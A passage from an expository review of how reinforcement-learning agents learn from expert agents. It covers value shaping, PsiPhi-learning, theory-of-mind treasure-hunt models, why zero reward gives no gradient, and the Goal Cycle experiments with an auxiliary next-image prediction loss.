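In the best case, this observer earned 130 per cent more than a standard deep Q-network, which learns from reward alone. A version for experts whose actions differ from the observer's learned up to 64 per cent faster than the methods it was compared with. However, the recordings contain no rewards, so $L^E$ uses the reward the observer received for its own move, even if the expert's move led somewhere else. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also assume that the observer and expert have the same objectives, an assumption Price and Boutilier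 do not make. A network can also learn about its world less directly, by training to predict its next observation, as in the experiments by Ndousse and colleagues.

### What is valuable

An observer can also treat the expert's choices themselves as evidence of what is worth doing. The value shaping rule that Keßler and colleagues simulated does this by adding a fixed bonus $\kappa$ for each action $a^E$ that the expert takes in a state $s^E$:

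$$Q(s^E, a^E) \leftarrow Q(s^E, a^E) + \kappa$$

If the learner values going left at 3 and going right at 2, and then sees the expert go right, a bonus of 2 puts right ahead at 4. Decision biasing doesn't change the values directly, but mixes the learner's own policy with one that follows the expert:

$$\pi = (1-\omega)\,\pi^{\text{own}} + \omega\,\pi^{\text{follow}}$$

A larger $\omega$ means more following. Neither rule includes any guess about what the expert believes or wants.

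Even so, learners that had an internal model of the grid developed one more like the expert's. Keßler and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations on grids with four reward sites, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75. At the end of each, they compared the learner's estimates of where each move leads with the expert's. Both rules produced a closer match than learning alone did, especially near the rewards. They attribute this to the bias taking the learner through the places the expert visits. The learner builds its model from its own experience there, then uses it to practise in simulation.

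To see how flexible this knowledge was, the researchers changed the task after the expert had left. When they swapped the values of two reward sites, nearly all the learners did worse at first. The value shapers' bonuses, in particular, could now point to the wrong site. Learners with an internal model recovered. When the researchers moved the starting positions by one cell, the social learners with a model kept their lead over the best lone learner. The walls never moved, so the simulations don't show whether the learners could adapt to a new layout.

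Keßler and colleagues chose the social learners' settings to maximise reward during the ten episodes with the expert. When they included the learning rates in this search, it repeatedly settled on low values, which suppressed individual learning and led to poor results after the expert left. They therefore fixed the rates at the values that worked best for lone learners. Tuning an agent to do well beside an expert can evidently produce one that learns little for itself, much like the followers that Borsa and colleagues trained.

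### What the other agent wants

Value shaping rewards whatever the expert does, which works well when both agents want the same thing. On a motorway, though, the drivers around a self-driving car are going to different places. Following one of them off at the next exit may be useless, but the way that driver changes lanes could still be worth copying.

Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, try to separate what drivers like these have in common from what each of them wants. Their observer needs to see the other agents' actions as well as their states, and to know which agent produced each trajectory. It doesn't see their rewards or goals. The method splits an agent's reward into features of the environment, $\phi$, which all agents share, and preferences, $w$, which belong to one agent:

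$$r(s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot w$$

In a game with red and green coins, $\phi$ might count the coins of each colour an agent picks up in one step, and $w$ would give the value of each colour to that agent. The method also estimates $\psi^k(s,a)$, the discounted total of each feature that agent $k$ will collect if it takes action $a$ and then continues as usual. Multiplying $\psi^k$ by the observer's own preferences gives how valuable it would be for the observer to behave like agent $k$.

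Suppose one agent's behaviour would bring in 3 red coins and 2 green, and another's would bring in 2 red and no green. The observer gains 1 for each red coin and loses 1 for each green, so its preferences are $w^N = (1, -1)$. The first agent's behaviour is worth $3 - 2 = 1$ to it and the second's is worth 2. It should act like the second agent, even though the first collects more red coins. In general, the observer chooses

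$$\pi^N(s) = \arg\max_a \max_k\, \psi^k(s,a) \cdot w^N$$

where $k$ runs over the other agents and the observer itself. It can therefore copy a different agent in each state, or none.

The observer is not given the features or the other agents' preferences. It first uses a behavioural cloning loss to fit $\psi^k$ and $w^k$ so that they predict agent $k$'s actions, assuming that agents usually choose what is best for them. It then looks for features $\phi$ that would add up to the fitted $\psi^k$. The same features must also fit its own rewards, so what it learns about the others helps it understand its own task.

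In a simulated motorway, pure imitation learned fastest when the other cars had the same task as the observer, and PsiPhi-learning did nearly as well. When the other cars stood still, imitation did very badly, while PsiPhi-learning matched ordinary reinforcement learning. When the other cars preferred different speeds, lanes and following distances, PsiPhi-learning did better than every other method tested. Filos and colleagues ran each method only three times, so small differences mean little, but imitation did worse by a wide margin among stationary cars.

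Separating preferences from features also helps when the observer's own goal changes. In a coin game, the researchers gave trained agents a new task in which red coins were good and green ones bad. The PsiPhi learner scored 0.2 out of 1 immediately and 1 after one episode. SQIL, an imitation method, still scored 0 after one episode and had reached 1 by the next test, after 100 episodes.

The inferred preferences are less reliable in complicated environments. Filos and colleagues trained new agents on the rewards the method had inferred for other agents. These new agents achieved 92 per cent of the return of agents trained on the true rewards on a simulated roundabout and 77 per cent in the coin game, but only 35 per cent in FruitBot, a video game that agents play from the screen image.

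An observer can also infer a goal to decide whether watching is worthwhile. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a treasure hunt. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe and want. Each player had to reach one of three chests, some of them behind a red or blue barrier. To pass a barrier, the player needed an amulet of the same colour, which only one of the wizards of that colour had. A second, computer-controlled character knew which wizard had it. On each turn, the player could watch this character take one step for a small penalty, or move for a larger one.

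The researchers' model starts with a probability for each goal the character might have, and updates it after every step:

$$P(g \mid a_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid g)$$

In a simplified version, the character already knows the map and is equally likely to be heading for either of two chests. A step to the right has probability 0.8 if it is heading for chest B and 0.2 if it is heading for chest C. After one step to the right, the probability that it is heading for B is 80 per cent, and after two it is 94 per cent. The model then simulates what the character would do next and continues watching only if that should reduce the total effort of reaching its own chest.

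Ying and colleagues recruited 222 people and compared their choices with the model's in 54 versions of the game. The number of steps people spent watching correlated strongly with the model's predictions ($r = 0.83$). The model completed the game at an average cost of 76.7, and people averaged 77.4. A version of the model that assumed the character always shared its goal had a cost of 83.7. Another version, which inferred goals but didn't compare watching with exploring, had a cost of 78.9, so inferring goals accounted for most of the reduction from 83.7 to 76.7.

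In one map, the character's first steps showed that it was heading for a chest the player didn't need. People stopped watching after 3.9 steps on average, and the model stopped after 3. A model that couldn't infer goals had to keep watching until the character met a wizard or reached its chest.

The treasure hunt is better evidence about people than about artificial agents. The researchers programmed the model with the rules, the map and a planner instead of training it, and the character it watched had perfect information. By watching, the model learned only where an amulet was, which is useful but isn't a skill.

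An agent can evaluate what happens to another agent without working out what the other wants. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) have each agent learn to predict its own reward and then apply the same predictor to other agents' observations and actions. This estimates what another agent's situation would be worth to the agent itself. They used the method to encourage cooperation. In one game, some agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that others can leave and earn 10. Agents that learned only from their own rewards never pulled the lever, whereas the best version of the method achieved the highest possible total reward for the group.

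The observer's prediction for the other agent is wrong when the two value things differently. If an apple is worth 1 to the observer and 2 to the other agent, the observer predicts 1. But when the observer wants to learn a skill, its own value is what matters. Price and Boutilier suggested much the same idea as a way to drop their assumption of a known reward. Mohamed and colleagues did not test the idea for learning skills, and their agents receive the others' observations, which an implicit social learner doesn't have.

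### Does an observer need to infer goals?

Keßler and colleagues argue that inferring what others think takes a lot of computation and is often impractical, and that flexible knowledge can spread through simple cues without such inference. Ying and colleagues accept that simple rules, such as copying the most successful agent, can be powerful, but argue that people also reason about others' goals and beliefs, which lets them learn from sparse and indirect evidence.

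Both positions fit the situations in which they were studied. The expert in Keßler and colleagues' grid seeks the same rewards as the learner, and the learner can see everything it needs to copy it. Almost anything the expert does is therefore good for the learner too, and knowing the expert's reasons would add little. In the treasure hunt, the character had a different goal from the player in half of the versions, and every step of watching carried a penalty. An observer that assumed a shared goal was therefore penalised for watching steps that could not help it.

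An observer can learn from an expert with a different goal without inferring that goal. Price and Boutilier's observer could do this because it saw the full state. It learned a shortcut by recording where the expert went and applying its own reward. Ignoring the expert's goal can mean more exploration, though. In four further mazes, where the expert and observer had different best routes, the observer could still learn, but it needed to explore more when the states where they disagreed were further from any state where they agreed.

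Inferring goals seems to matter more when some facts are hidden from the observer. If a character looking for a blue amulet walks past a blue wizard, that wizard doesn't have it, but if the character is looking for a red amulet, the observer learns nothing about the blue one. Similarly, when the person with the bottle walks past two bins, that is evidence that the bins are wrong for bottles only if the person was trying to throw the bottle away. Inferring goals is most useful when the observer has to work out hidden facts from behaviour, or has to decide early whether to keep watching. When the observer can see the results and judge them by its own reward, simpler methods are probably enough.

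No experiment here compares the two approaches directly. Keßler and colleagues list not testing a learner that infers goals as a limitation of their work, and Ying and colleagues did not test a rule like value shaping. A useful comparison would put both kinds of learner in the same environment and vary the expert's goal separately from what the observer can see.

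## Why does reward alone rarely teach an agent to learn from others?

Price and Boutilier gave their observer a rule for using the expert's movements, and Keßler and colleagues built copying into their learners. Borsa and colleagues put an ordinary reinforcement learner, without any such rule, in a set of rooms with an expert and rewarded it only when it reached the goal. It still learned to use the expert, though the rooms suited this kind of learning unusually well.

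### Following an expert that knows the way

The observer learned with A3C, a standard algorithm that trains a policy and an estimate of future reward together. Its first task was the one described earlier, in which the expert knew which of the eight corners of two rooms held the goal. The observer's map had separate layers for the walls, its own position, the expert's position and, in some runs, the goal. Whenever the expert reached the goal, it reappeared at a random place and set off again, so the observer had several chances to see where it went.

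When the map didn't show the goal, an agent that ignored the expert had to search the corners. If it visited them in a fixed order, it would need to visit 4.5 corners on average to find the goal. Early in training, agents performed about equally with or without an expert. Later, those with an expert began to use it and performed much better.

The researchers then moved the agents to three rooms and finally four. With four rooms and a hidden goal, lone agents sometimes failed to reach the goal. Agents that could watch an expert succeeded in the new layout almost immediately.

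In a harder version, the observer saw only a window the size of one room, centred on itself, so it could learn from the expert only by keeping up with it. The expert made no difference in a single room but helped in two rooms when the goal was hidden. In three and four rooms, agents with an expert did at least as well as lone agents that could see the goal whenever it came into view.

These observers had learned to stay close to the expert, so they could find goals in nine rooms after training in at most four, but couldn't find them without the expert. To break the dependence, Borsa and colleagues hid the expert with probability 0.25 for 250,000 steps, a quarter of the usual training for one layout. They then raised the probability to 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The resulting agent could find goals alone. Watching doesn't fully explain this result, because the agent also got more solitary practice as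 the expert was hidden more often.

The observers did more than repeat the expert's moves. In one variant they could also move diagonally, which the expert could not, and they did so more than half the time.

### What the expert has to reveal

Ndousse and colleagues conclude from this work that observers did better than lone agents only when the expert acted on information hidden from the observers. The experiments with rooms fit this conclusion, but two further tests by Borsa and colleagues complicate it.

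In the first test, two fruits looked the same to the observer, and only the expert could tell them apart. One was worth 1 to the observer and −1 to the expert, and the other was the reverse. Copying the expert would therefore have earned the observer −1. Through reward, the observer learned to use the expert's knowledge by seeing which fruit the expert was heading for and taking the other one.

In the other test, the expert knew no more than the observer. Both agents wanted the same fruit, which gave a reward of 1, while the wrong fruit gave −0.1. The expert had to guess, and then the expert's colour briefly changed to show whether it was right. The observer learned to wait for the colour change and then go straight to the good fruit. A lone agent that remembers its first choice picks wrongly half the time and then corrects itself, so waiting raises the average reward by only 0.05 per episode.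 The expert doesn't need privileged information, as long as the observer can learn something new from its behaviour or results.

Memory mattered more in the fruit tests than in the rooms. When the observer had the map, the expert helped a network without memory as well as one with it, because following requires only the expert's current position. In the fruit tests, the observer had to act on something it saw earlier, and the successful observers had memory. Working out which action an expert took would also require at least two successive observations.

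An agent can keep following an expert after it no longer needs to. In a physics simulation, a four-legged learner first shared a room with an expert, and only the expert could see the goal. The learner then moved to two rooms where it could also detect the goal. It stayed close to a new expert and found its first rewards much sooner than a similar learner that had no expert. By the end of training, both learners performed equally well with the expert removed.

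### An open door and a gradient of zero

Borsa and colleagues also show that adding a visible expert can't lower the best reward an agent could achieve, provided the expert doesn't interfere. The agent can ignore the expert and follow any policy it could have followed alone. So a good policy still exists, but reinforcement learning has to find it, and Ndousse and colleagues use the key-and-door example to explain why it often won't.

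Suppose the observer has never reached the goal, and it wanders while the expert picks up a key and opens the door in full view. The observer would rarely open the door by moving at random, so seeing it open should be valuable.

Many algorithms improve a policy by following its gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights to increase reward. For one episode of $T$ steps, the basic estimate $g$ of the gradient is

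$$g = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t), \qquad R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1}\, r_T$$

The policy-gradient update uses only the observer's own observations, actions and rewards. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the change in weights that would make the observer more likely to take action $a_t$ when it sees $o_t$. The algorithm multiplies this term by $R_t$, the discounted reward the observer collected after that step.

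If a five-step episode ends at the goal with a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the multipliers are 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and training reinforces all five actions. If the observer doesn't reach the goal, all five multipliers are 0, and so is the sum. The open door is part of $o_t$ in the formula, but its term is also multiplied by zero, so the weights end up the same as if the expert had been absent.

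A3C and similar algorithms replace $R_t$ with an advantage, which is the reward the agent collected minus the reward it expected. At the start of training the expectations are random, so the advantages aren't zero. But the updates they cause reflect the random starting weights and contain no information about how to open doors. These updates fade as the agent, which never earns a reward, learns to expect none.

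Developers meet the same problem when they train language models on questions with right and wrong answers. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to a question and calculates each one's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, every advantage is zero, and the rewards give the model no learning signal. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that this kind of collapse affected 74 per cent of groups when a one-billion-parameter model trained on a set of programming problems.

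*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that scoring each step of an answer separately doesn't solve the problem if the scores depend on attempts that all fail. When the scores came from other models that sometimes succeeded, they were no longer zero, but the model in training still failed at the hard task.

### How Q-learning loses the same signal

Q-learning seems to offer a way out, because it can learn from a step that brings no reward. It estimates $Q(o,a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ on seeing $o$, and trains the network to reduce the error

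$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o', a') - Q(o, a)\right)^2$$

where $o'$ is the next observation. An untrained network gives small random values. Suppose the best value at $o'$ happens to be 0.1 and $Q(o,a)$ is −0.05. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no reward, the target for $Q(o,a)$ is 0.09, so training raises it. The number itself is meaningless, but to fit it the network has to relate what it sees now to what it sees next. For a while, then, the network has some reason to register a door opening.

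Ndousse and colleagues show that this soon stops. As long as no reward arrives, each round of updates discounts the values again. After 50 rounds, a value of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.0005. Once all the values are close to zero, the error for a new observation $\tilde o$ of the open door becomes

$$\left(0 + \gamma \cdot 0 - Q(\tilde o, a)\right)^2$$

The network minimises this by giving $\tilde o$ a value of zero. It can do so by outputting zero for every input, without learning to tell an open door from a closed one or what leads to either.

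This also prevents the observer from learning what the expert does. The observer never receives the expert's actions, so it could discover the expert's policy only by learning to predict how its own observations change, and neither formula requires that until reward arrives. Price and Boutilier's observer avoided the problem because it counted the expert's transitions separately and already knew which states were rewarding, so it could work out that the open door was valuable before ever going through it.

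Both arguments apply only while reward is exactly zero. In the environment Ndousse and colleagues built for their main experiments, an agent always earns 1 for the first goal it touches, so it does get a gradient. Even so, agents trained beside experts on reward alone never learned to go on to the other goals, probably because the first reward was the same whatever the expert did. An agent can learn to watch from reward only if some of that reward depends on what the expert reveals.

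### When a perfect view makes the expert irrelevant

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* contains a short proof that none of the reward can depend on learning from others when the agent sees the full state, has a table entry for every state, and receives a reward that the expert doesn't affect.

To see how the proof works, split the state into two parts. Let $e$ be the expert's position and $x$ be everything else, including the observer's own position and the goal. The expert also must not change where the observer's actions lead, an assumption that Borsa and colleagues state explicitly. Start with every value at zero and update them all repeatedly:

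$$Q_{k+1}(x,e,a) = r(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_k(x',a')$$

After one update, $Q_1(x,e,a) = r(x,a)$, which is the same for every $e$. If the values don't depend on $e$ after $k$ updates, they don't after $k+1$ either, because nothing on the right-hand side introduces a dependence on $e$. So the values never depend on $e$, and the best action in a given $x$ is the same wherever the expert is.

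Adding the expert's position to the table may even slow learning. On a grid of 100 cells, it turns 100 entries for the observer's own position into 10,000, and the observer has to learn each one separately.

In such a world, an agent trained on reward alone won't learn to use the expert's movements, but it may if one of the proof's assumptions fails.

Reward can teach an observer to follow an expert under partial observability, when the expert knows something the observer can't see. Suppose a goal worth 1 is equally likely to be at the left or right end of a corridor, and the observer has one try. If the observer can see the goal, it gets 1 by walking there, whichever way the expert goes. If the goal is hidden from the observer but the expert knows where it is, the observer gets 1 by going the same way as the expert and 0 by going the other way. If it ignores the expert, it gets 0.5 on average.

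But hiding the goal makes an expert worth following only if the expert knows the goal. If the expert is guessing too, following it is worth 0.5, the same as ignoring it. The hidden fact also doesn't have to be behind a wall. In the DeepMind study, the agents had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which they could not have worked out even by seeing all the spheres.

A neural network approximates values using the same weights for many states, so what it learns in one state affects its values in others. If the expert is often near rewarding places, the network may come to value being near the expert, even in states where the expert adds no information. The proof doesn't exclude this because it assumes a table of values, but there is little evidence that the effect is enough to produce copying. Borsa and colleagues tested agents that used neural networks and could see the whole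 map, including the goal, so the table was the only assumption of the proof that didn't hold. The expert didn't affect how fast these agents learned or how well they eventually performed. However, their world was small enough for a network to treat almost as exactly as a table would, and a larger one might give a different result.

If two agents share a reward or compete for the same food, the expert's behaviour affects how much reward the observer can expect, even when the observer sees the full state and stores its values in a table. The observer then has a reason to take account of the expert, but it may learn to cooperate or keep out of the way instead of learning from the expert.

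Agents have learned to copy others by maximising payoff in at least one cooperative setting. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2022) trained an agent to choose strategies in a search game. Maximising the overall payoff led it to copy others and to favour neighbours that were doing well. However, the agent had to learn when and whom to copy, whereas an observer in a shared world must also work out which actions would reproduce movements it only partly sees.

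Reward may not be enough even when none of the proof's assumptions about tables and full views holds. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained an agent, a neural network with memory, alongside an expert in a world where the correct order of the goals was hidden. Without an extra objective that made it track the expert's position, the agent treated other agents as "noisy background information" and scored zero.

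### What has to be true for reward to work

Watching an expert helps only if the expert reveals a hidden fact or a skill the observer hasn't found for itself. This could help explain why Ye and colleagues found no benefit from visible experts, since agents that couldn't see the expert already averaged 15.44 achievements per episode, compared with the expert's 15.84.

Exploring alone must also cost more than watching. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, returned to the treasure hunt with a model that compares the two costs directly. It estimates the cost of watching another character as

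$$Q_{\text{obs}} = \sum_i p_i \left(c\,T_i + C_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of hypothesis $i$ about what the character wants and believes, $c$ is the cost of watching one step, $T_i$ is the number of steps worth watching under that hypothesis, and $C_i$ is the cost of finishing the task afterwards.

Suppose the player loses 12 points by finishing alone and 0.5 points for each step spent watching a character, who is equally likely to be useful or useless. If the character is useful, four steps of watching reduce the remaining loss to 6. If not, the player discovers this after two steps and still loses 12 by finishing alone. The expected loss from watching first is $0.5 \times (2 + 6) + 0.5 \times (1 + 12) = 10.5$, so watching is worthwhile. If the wizards are so close that finishing alone loses only 6 points, and knowing the right one would reduce this only to 5, the expected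 loss from watching first is 7, so the player should go without watching.

People behaved similarly. In three maps where the player started near the wizards, people hardly watched. Across the maps of that experiment, the model's predictions of how long people would watch correlated at 0.94 with how long they did, compared with 0.06 for a version that inferred goals but ignored the cost of exploring.

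The model calculates these penalties in advance, whereas a reinforcement learner has to discover them through reward. But penalties appear to matter for trained agents too. When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty for visiting goals in the wrong order, their agents learned to solve the task by themselves and did not rely on the experts.

The penalty for mistakes during exploration must be large enough to make the expert worth watching, but too large a penalty stops agents from learning to watch. Agents that make many mistakes learn to avoid the goals after the first one, so they get no further rewards from which to learn the value of watching. Bhoopchand and colleagues therefore list an easily found first reward among the unstated assumptions of their method.

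Finally, the observer needs to represent what the expert is doing before that behaviour has led to any reward. In the map experiments, Borsa and colleagues supplied much of this representation by giving the expert's position its own layer, so the network didn't have to find the expert in an image. Ndousse and colleagues instead trained their network to predict its next observation as well as to earn reward, so an unexpected open door changes the weights even when the observer gets no reward. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest that extra help might be unnecessary in a simple enough environment or with a more powerful learning algorithm.

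## What made agents learn from experts in the Goal Cycle experiments?

Ndousse and colleagues built a small game called Goal Cycle, in which exploring alone brings penalties and experts are easy to find and recognise. Even so, standard reinforcement learning didn't teach observers to use the experts. Most observers learned to do so once they also trained to predict what they would see next. A more powerful learning algorithm might not need this extra training.

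### A hidden order and a penalty for guessing

Goal Cycle takes place on a 13 by 13 grid with some obstacles and three goals that look identical. Every episode starts with a new random layout. An agent sees only a 7 by 7 block of tiles, except any that obstacles hide, and can turn left, turn right or move forward. It can walk through goals and other agents, so experts can't block its path.

The goals have a hidden order, say A, B, C and back to A. An agent earns 1 for the first goal it touches, whichever that is. According to *Goal cycle environments*, a description of the software, the agent then earns a reward each time it goes to the next goal in the order. That reward is also 1, and the agent loses 1.5 for going to a wrong goal. An episode lasts about 250 steps, so an agent that knows the order can complete the cycle many times.

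After the first goal, an agent that doesn't know the order has two goals to choose from, and one of them is wrong. A random guess is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1.5) = -0.25$$

on average. With four goals, two of the three choices are wrong, and the average falls to

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-1.5) \approx -0.67$$

A beginner that wanders between three goals at random has an expected total of $1 - 10 \times 0.25 = -1.5$ after the first goal and ten more visits. If it had stopped after the first goal, it would have kept its 1 point, so reinforcement learning trains it to stop.

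For an agent that can remember the result, though, guessing is well worth the risk. Three goals have only two possible orders, so a single guess reveals the right one. If the guess is right, the agent earns 1 on each of the ten visits after the first goal. If it is wrong, the agent loses 1.5 on one visit and earns 1 on each of the other nine. Including the 1 earned at the first goal, the expected total is 9.75. But a beginner hasn't yet learned to use what a guess reveals, and because of the penalties it stops guessing before it learns to.

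Ndousse and colleagues produced their experts by starting with a smaller penalty and raising it gradually. With a penalty of 0.5, a random guess gains 0.25 on average, so the agent keeps visiting goals and has time to learn how to find the order. In one example, an agent trained for 81,920 episodes at 0.5 before the penalty rose to 1.

The experts therefore learned the skill without a more skilled agent to watch. The paper's finding that lone agents could not learn the task applies to those that faced the full penalty from the start. Agents could get past the penalty by watching experts or by training on a gentler schedule.

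### Colours that show success

Each agent's colour depends on a running score $c_t$. When the agent's latest reward $r_t$ is zero or more,

$$c_t = 0.99\,c_{t-1} + r_t$$

and a penalty resets $c_t$ to 0. The game then mixes blue and red, with a blue share of $1/(1+e^{-c_t})$. One recent reward makes an agent 73 per cent blue, and three in quick succession make it about 95 per cent blue. Without new rewards, the score halves in about 69 steps. (By this formula, an agent with a score of 0 is an even mix of the two colours, although Ndousse and colleagues describe it as red.)

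Ndousse, Eck and colleagues call these colours prestige cues, after the tendency of people and some animals to learn from individuals who seem successful. An agent can also see itself, so its own colour shows whether its last visit was right, according to *Learning Social Learning*, a November 2020 version of their paper. An observer can tell whether an expert's visit was right by watching for a change in the expert's colour.

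### Predicting the next view

The observers learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Their networks included a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries information from one step to the next. An agent without memory couldn't use the goals' order even after discovering it, because the goals look the same.

As the key-and-door example showed, a policy gradient contains no information about an expert's behaviour while every reward is zero. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-agent Social Reinforcement Learning Improves Generalization*, another early version of the paper, therefore added an auxiliary loss that doesn't depend on reward. From its memory $h_t$, which includes the current view, and its chosen action $a_t$, the network predicts the next image:

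$$\hat o_{t+1} = f(h_t, a_t)$$

Training reduces the average absolute difference between the prediction and the image that actually arrives:

$$L^{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left|o_{t+1} - \hat o_{t+1}\right|$$

Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.2 when a door is closed and 0.8 when it is open. If the network predicts a closed door and an expert opens it, the error for that pixel is 0.6, whether or not the observer gets a reward. To reduce such errors, the network has to represent the expert and the key, and learn what tends to happen when the expert reaches the key. To predict where the expert will appear next, it also has to learn something about how the expert behaves.

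This helps the policy because the two tasks share most of the network. The image passes through three convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, then through an ordinary layer and the LSTM. Separate branches then choose the action, estimate future reward and predict the next image. The full training objective is

$$L = L^{\pi} + 0.1\,L^{V} + 3\,L^{\text{pred}} - 10^{-5}L^{\text{ent}}$$

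where $L^{\pi}$ trains the policy, $L^{V}$ trains the estimate of future reward, and $L^{\text{ent}}$ is a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied.

The agent still has to learn from reward to copy an expert or to prefer an open door to a closed one, because the prediction loss encourages neither. In Goal Cycle, a visit that follows an expert round the right order earns 1, while a random visit loses 0.25 on average. If the network doesn't represent the expert, it can't distinguish these visits, so it learns that further visits are bad. Training it to predict makes it represent the expert, and it can then learn that some visits are good. This explanation of why the loss worked is plausible, but the experiments don't test each step.

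In this game, the auxiliary loss carries some information about reward. The colours in the images depend on rewards, so predicting the next image also involves predicting whether a visit will succeed. The loss also weights every pixel equally, even though an expert fills only one of the 49 tiles in view. Bhoopchand and colleagues later used an auxiliary loss that directly targeted the other player's position.

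### Experts and prediction were both necessary

In the main experiment, observers trained beside two experts for 1.5 million episodes, which took about 30 hours on a desktop computer. Ndousse and colleagues ran each variant with five random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the network's starting weights and the layouts the agents encounter.

| Observer | Experts present? | Auxiliary loss | Result |
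|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | No | Predict the next image | All seeds stopped after one goal, for a return of 1 |
| Plain social | Yes | None | All seeds got a return of at most 1 |
| Social with reconstruction | Yes | Reproduce the current image | Better than solo, but worse than prediction |
| Social with prediction | Yes | Predict the next image | 4 of 5 seeds beat their experts |
| Social with prediction, imperfect experts | Yes | Predict the next image | Better than solo, but only 1 of 5 seeds beat its experts |

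Solo agents with the auxiliary prediction loss did not get past the first goal, and neither did social agents that had experts around them but lacked the loss. So neither the loss nor the presence of experts was enough alone.

The reconstruction variant tests whether it is enough for the network to represent its surroundings better. To reconstruct the current image, the network has to represent what is in it, including any expert, but doesn't have to learn how things change. Reconstruction helped, so part of the benefit seems to come from registering that the expert is there. Prediction helped more, which fits the idea that learning how experts move is also useful.

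Ndousse and colleagues also trained an imitation learner by behavioural cloning, with direct access to the experts' states and actions. They regarded its performance as an upper limit on what an agent could gain from other agents. Most observers with the prediction loss did better than the imitation learner, although they could only watch the experts, and only some of the time.

The published paper is inconsistent about which variant beat the experts. In the text it is prediction, but in the caption to the main results the four successful seeds are labelled reconstruction. In the same caption in *Learning Social Learning*, they are labelled prediction. A chart of the prediction loss in the published appendix is also labelled reconstruction, so the published caption is almost certainly wrong.

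Five seeds is a small sample, especially when the results are all or nothing. Some observers reached expert level and others learned nothing useful, so an average describes neither group. This is why Ndousse and colleagues left confidence intervals off the training curves. If a method succeeds in four runs out of five, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 28 to 99 per cent.

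The contrast with plain social agents is still fairly convincing. Four of the five seeds with prediction beat their experts, and none of the five without it did. If the prediction loss made no difference, the chance of all four successes falling in the prediction group would be $5/210$, or about 2.4 per cent.

The evidence on imperfect experts is weaker. If expert quality made no difference, a gap at least as large as four successes against one would arise by chance about 10 per cent of the time. However, only one observer beat imperfect experts, even though they should be easier to beat. The skill of the experts probably does matter, but observers with imperfect experts still did better on average than agents that trained alone.

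### Letting the experts pay for exploration

An observer that only copied an expert's moves would also copy the expert's wrong guesses. The successful observers avoided this by waiting at the start of each episode while the experts worked out the correct order. They joined in only when it was safe to follow, so the experts incurred the penalties.

An agent that guesses the order of the goals earns less than one that knows it from the start. With each wrong guess, it loses 1.5 in penalties and the 1 it could have earned on that visit, a total of 2.5. With three goals, even the best guesser is wrong half the time, so it loses 1.25 on average. An observer that waits does better than the guesser if it misses less than 1.25 visits' worth of reward by waiting.

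An agent can gain more by watching when there are four goals, because they have six possible orders. A guesser that uses everything it learns makes 1.5 mistakes on average before it knows the order, which lowers its reward by 3.75. An observer can therefore wait about three times as long and still do as well as the guesser.

Economists call this free-riding. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) calculates how much a free rider can gain in a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit. A player repeatedly chooses among several options, such as restaurants, whose average quality is unknown. The player's regret is the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time.

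A good lone learner's regret grows at least in proportion to $\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. This logarithmic part of the regret doubles between round 100 and round 10,000. A free rider that watches such a learner can keep its own regret below a fixed limit, however long they play.

In one of their results, the free rider doesn't need to see any rewards if the other player is doing well overall. It only needs to count how often that player chooses each option. Similarly, an observer in Goal Cycle could in principle ignore the colours and wait to see which way an expert keeps circling. So the colours may not be essential, although they could reveal the order sooner and make the strategy easier to learn.

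This result assumes that everyone values the options the same way. When players have different tastes, Jung and colleagues prove that a free rider needs to know both the others' tastes and their rewards to avoid logarithmic regret. All agents in Goal Cycle want the same order, so the experiments test the easier case. The free rider in the proofs also follows a predesigned strategy, whereas the observers in Goal Cycle had to learn theirs through training.

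### New places and new experts

Ndousse and colleagues next tested whether observers that had trained with three goals could use experts in environments they had never seen. They froze the observers' weights and supplied new experts that knew each environment. The new environments were Goal Cycle with four goals, Four Rooms (17 by 17 tiles) and Maze (19 by 19 tiles). In Four Rooms and Maze, walls hide a single goal, which the agent must find within a time limit.

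The observers did well in all three. The experts from the three-goal game are the most informative comparison, because they had mastered the original task but had not learned to rely on others. With four goals, they repeatedly visited goals in the wrong order and received large negative scores. They also did poorly in Maze, and the observers beat them in both environments.

Agents that had trained alone also did poorly, but this comparison is less informative because they had learned only to stop after one goal. The behavioural clones did worse than the original experts everywhere. They had learned to reproduce actions that suited the three-goal game and could not adjust when the new experts behaved differently.

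The size of the advantage is uncertain. In *Learning Social Learning*, which covers only the four-goal and Four Rooms tests, each average uses the best three of five seeds. Leaving out the worst two can make a method look far more reliable than it is when some runs fail completely. The final paper shows each seed separately and describes its averages only as covering multiple seeds.

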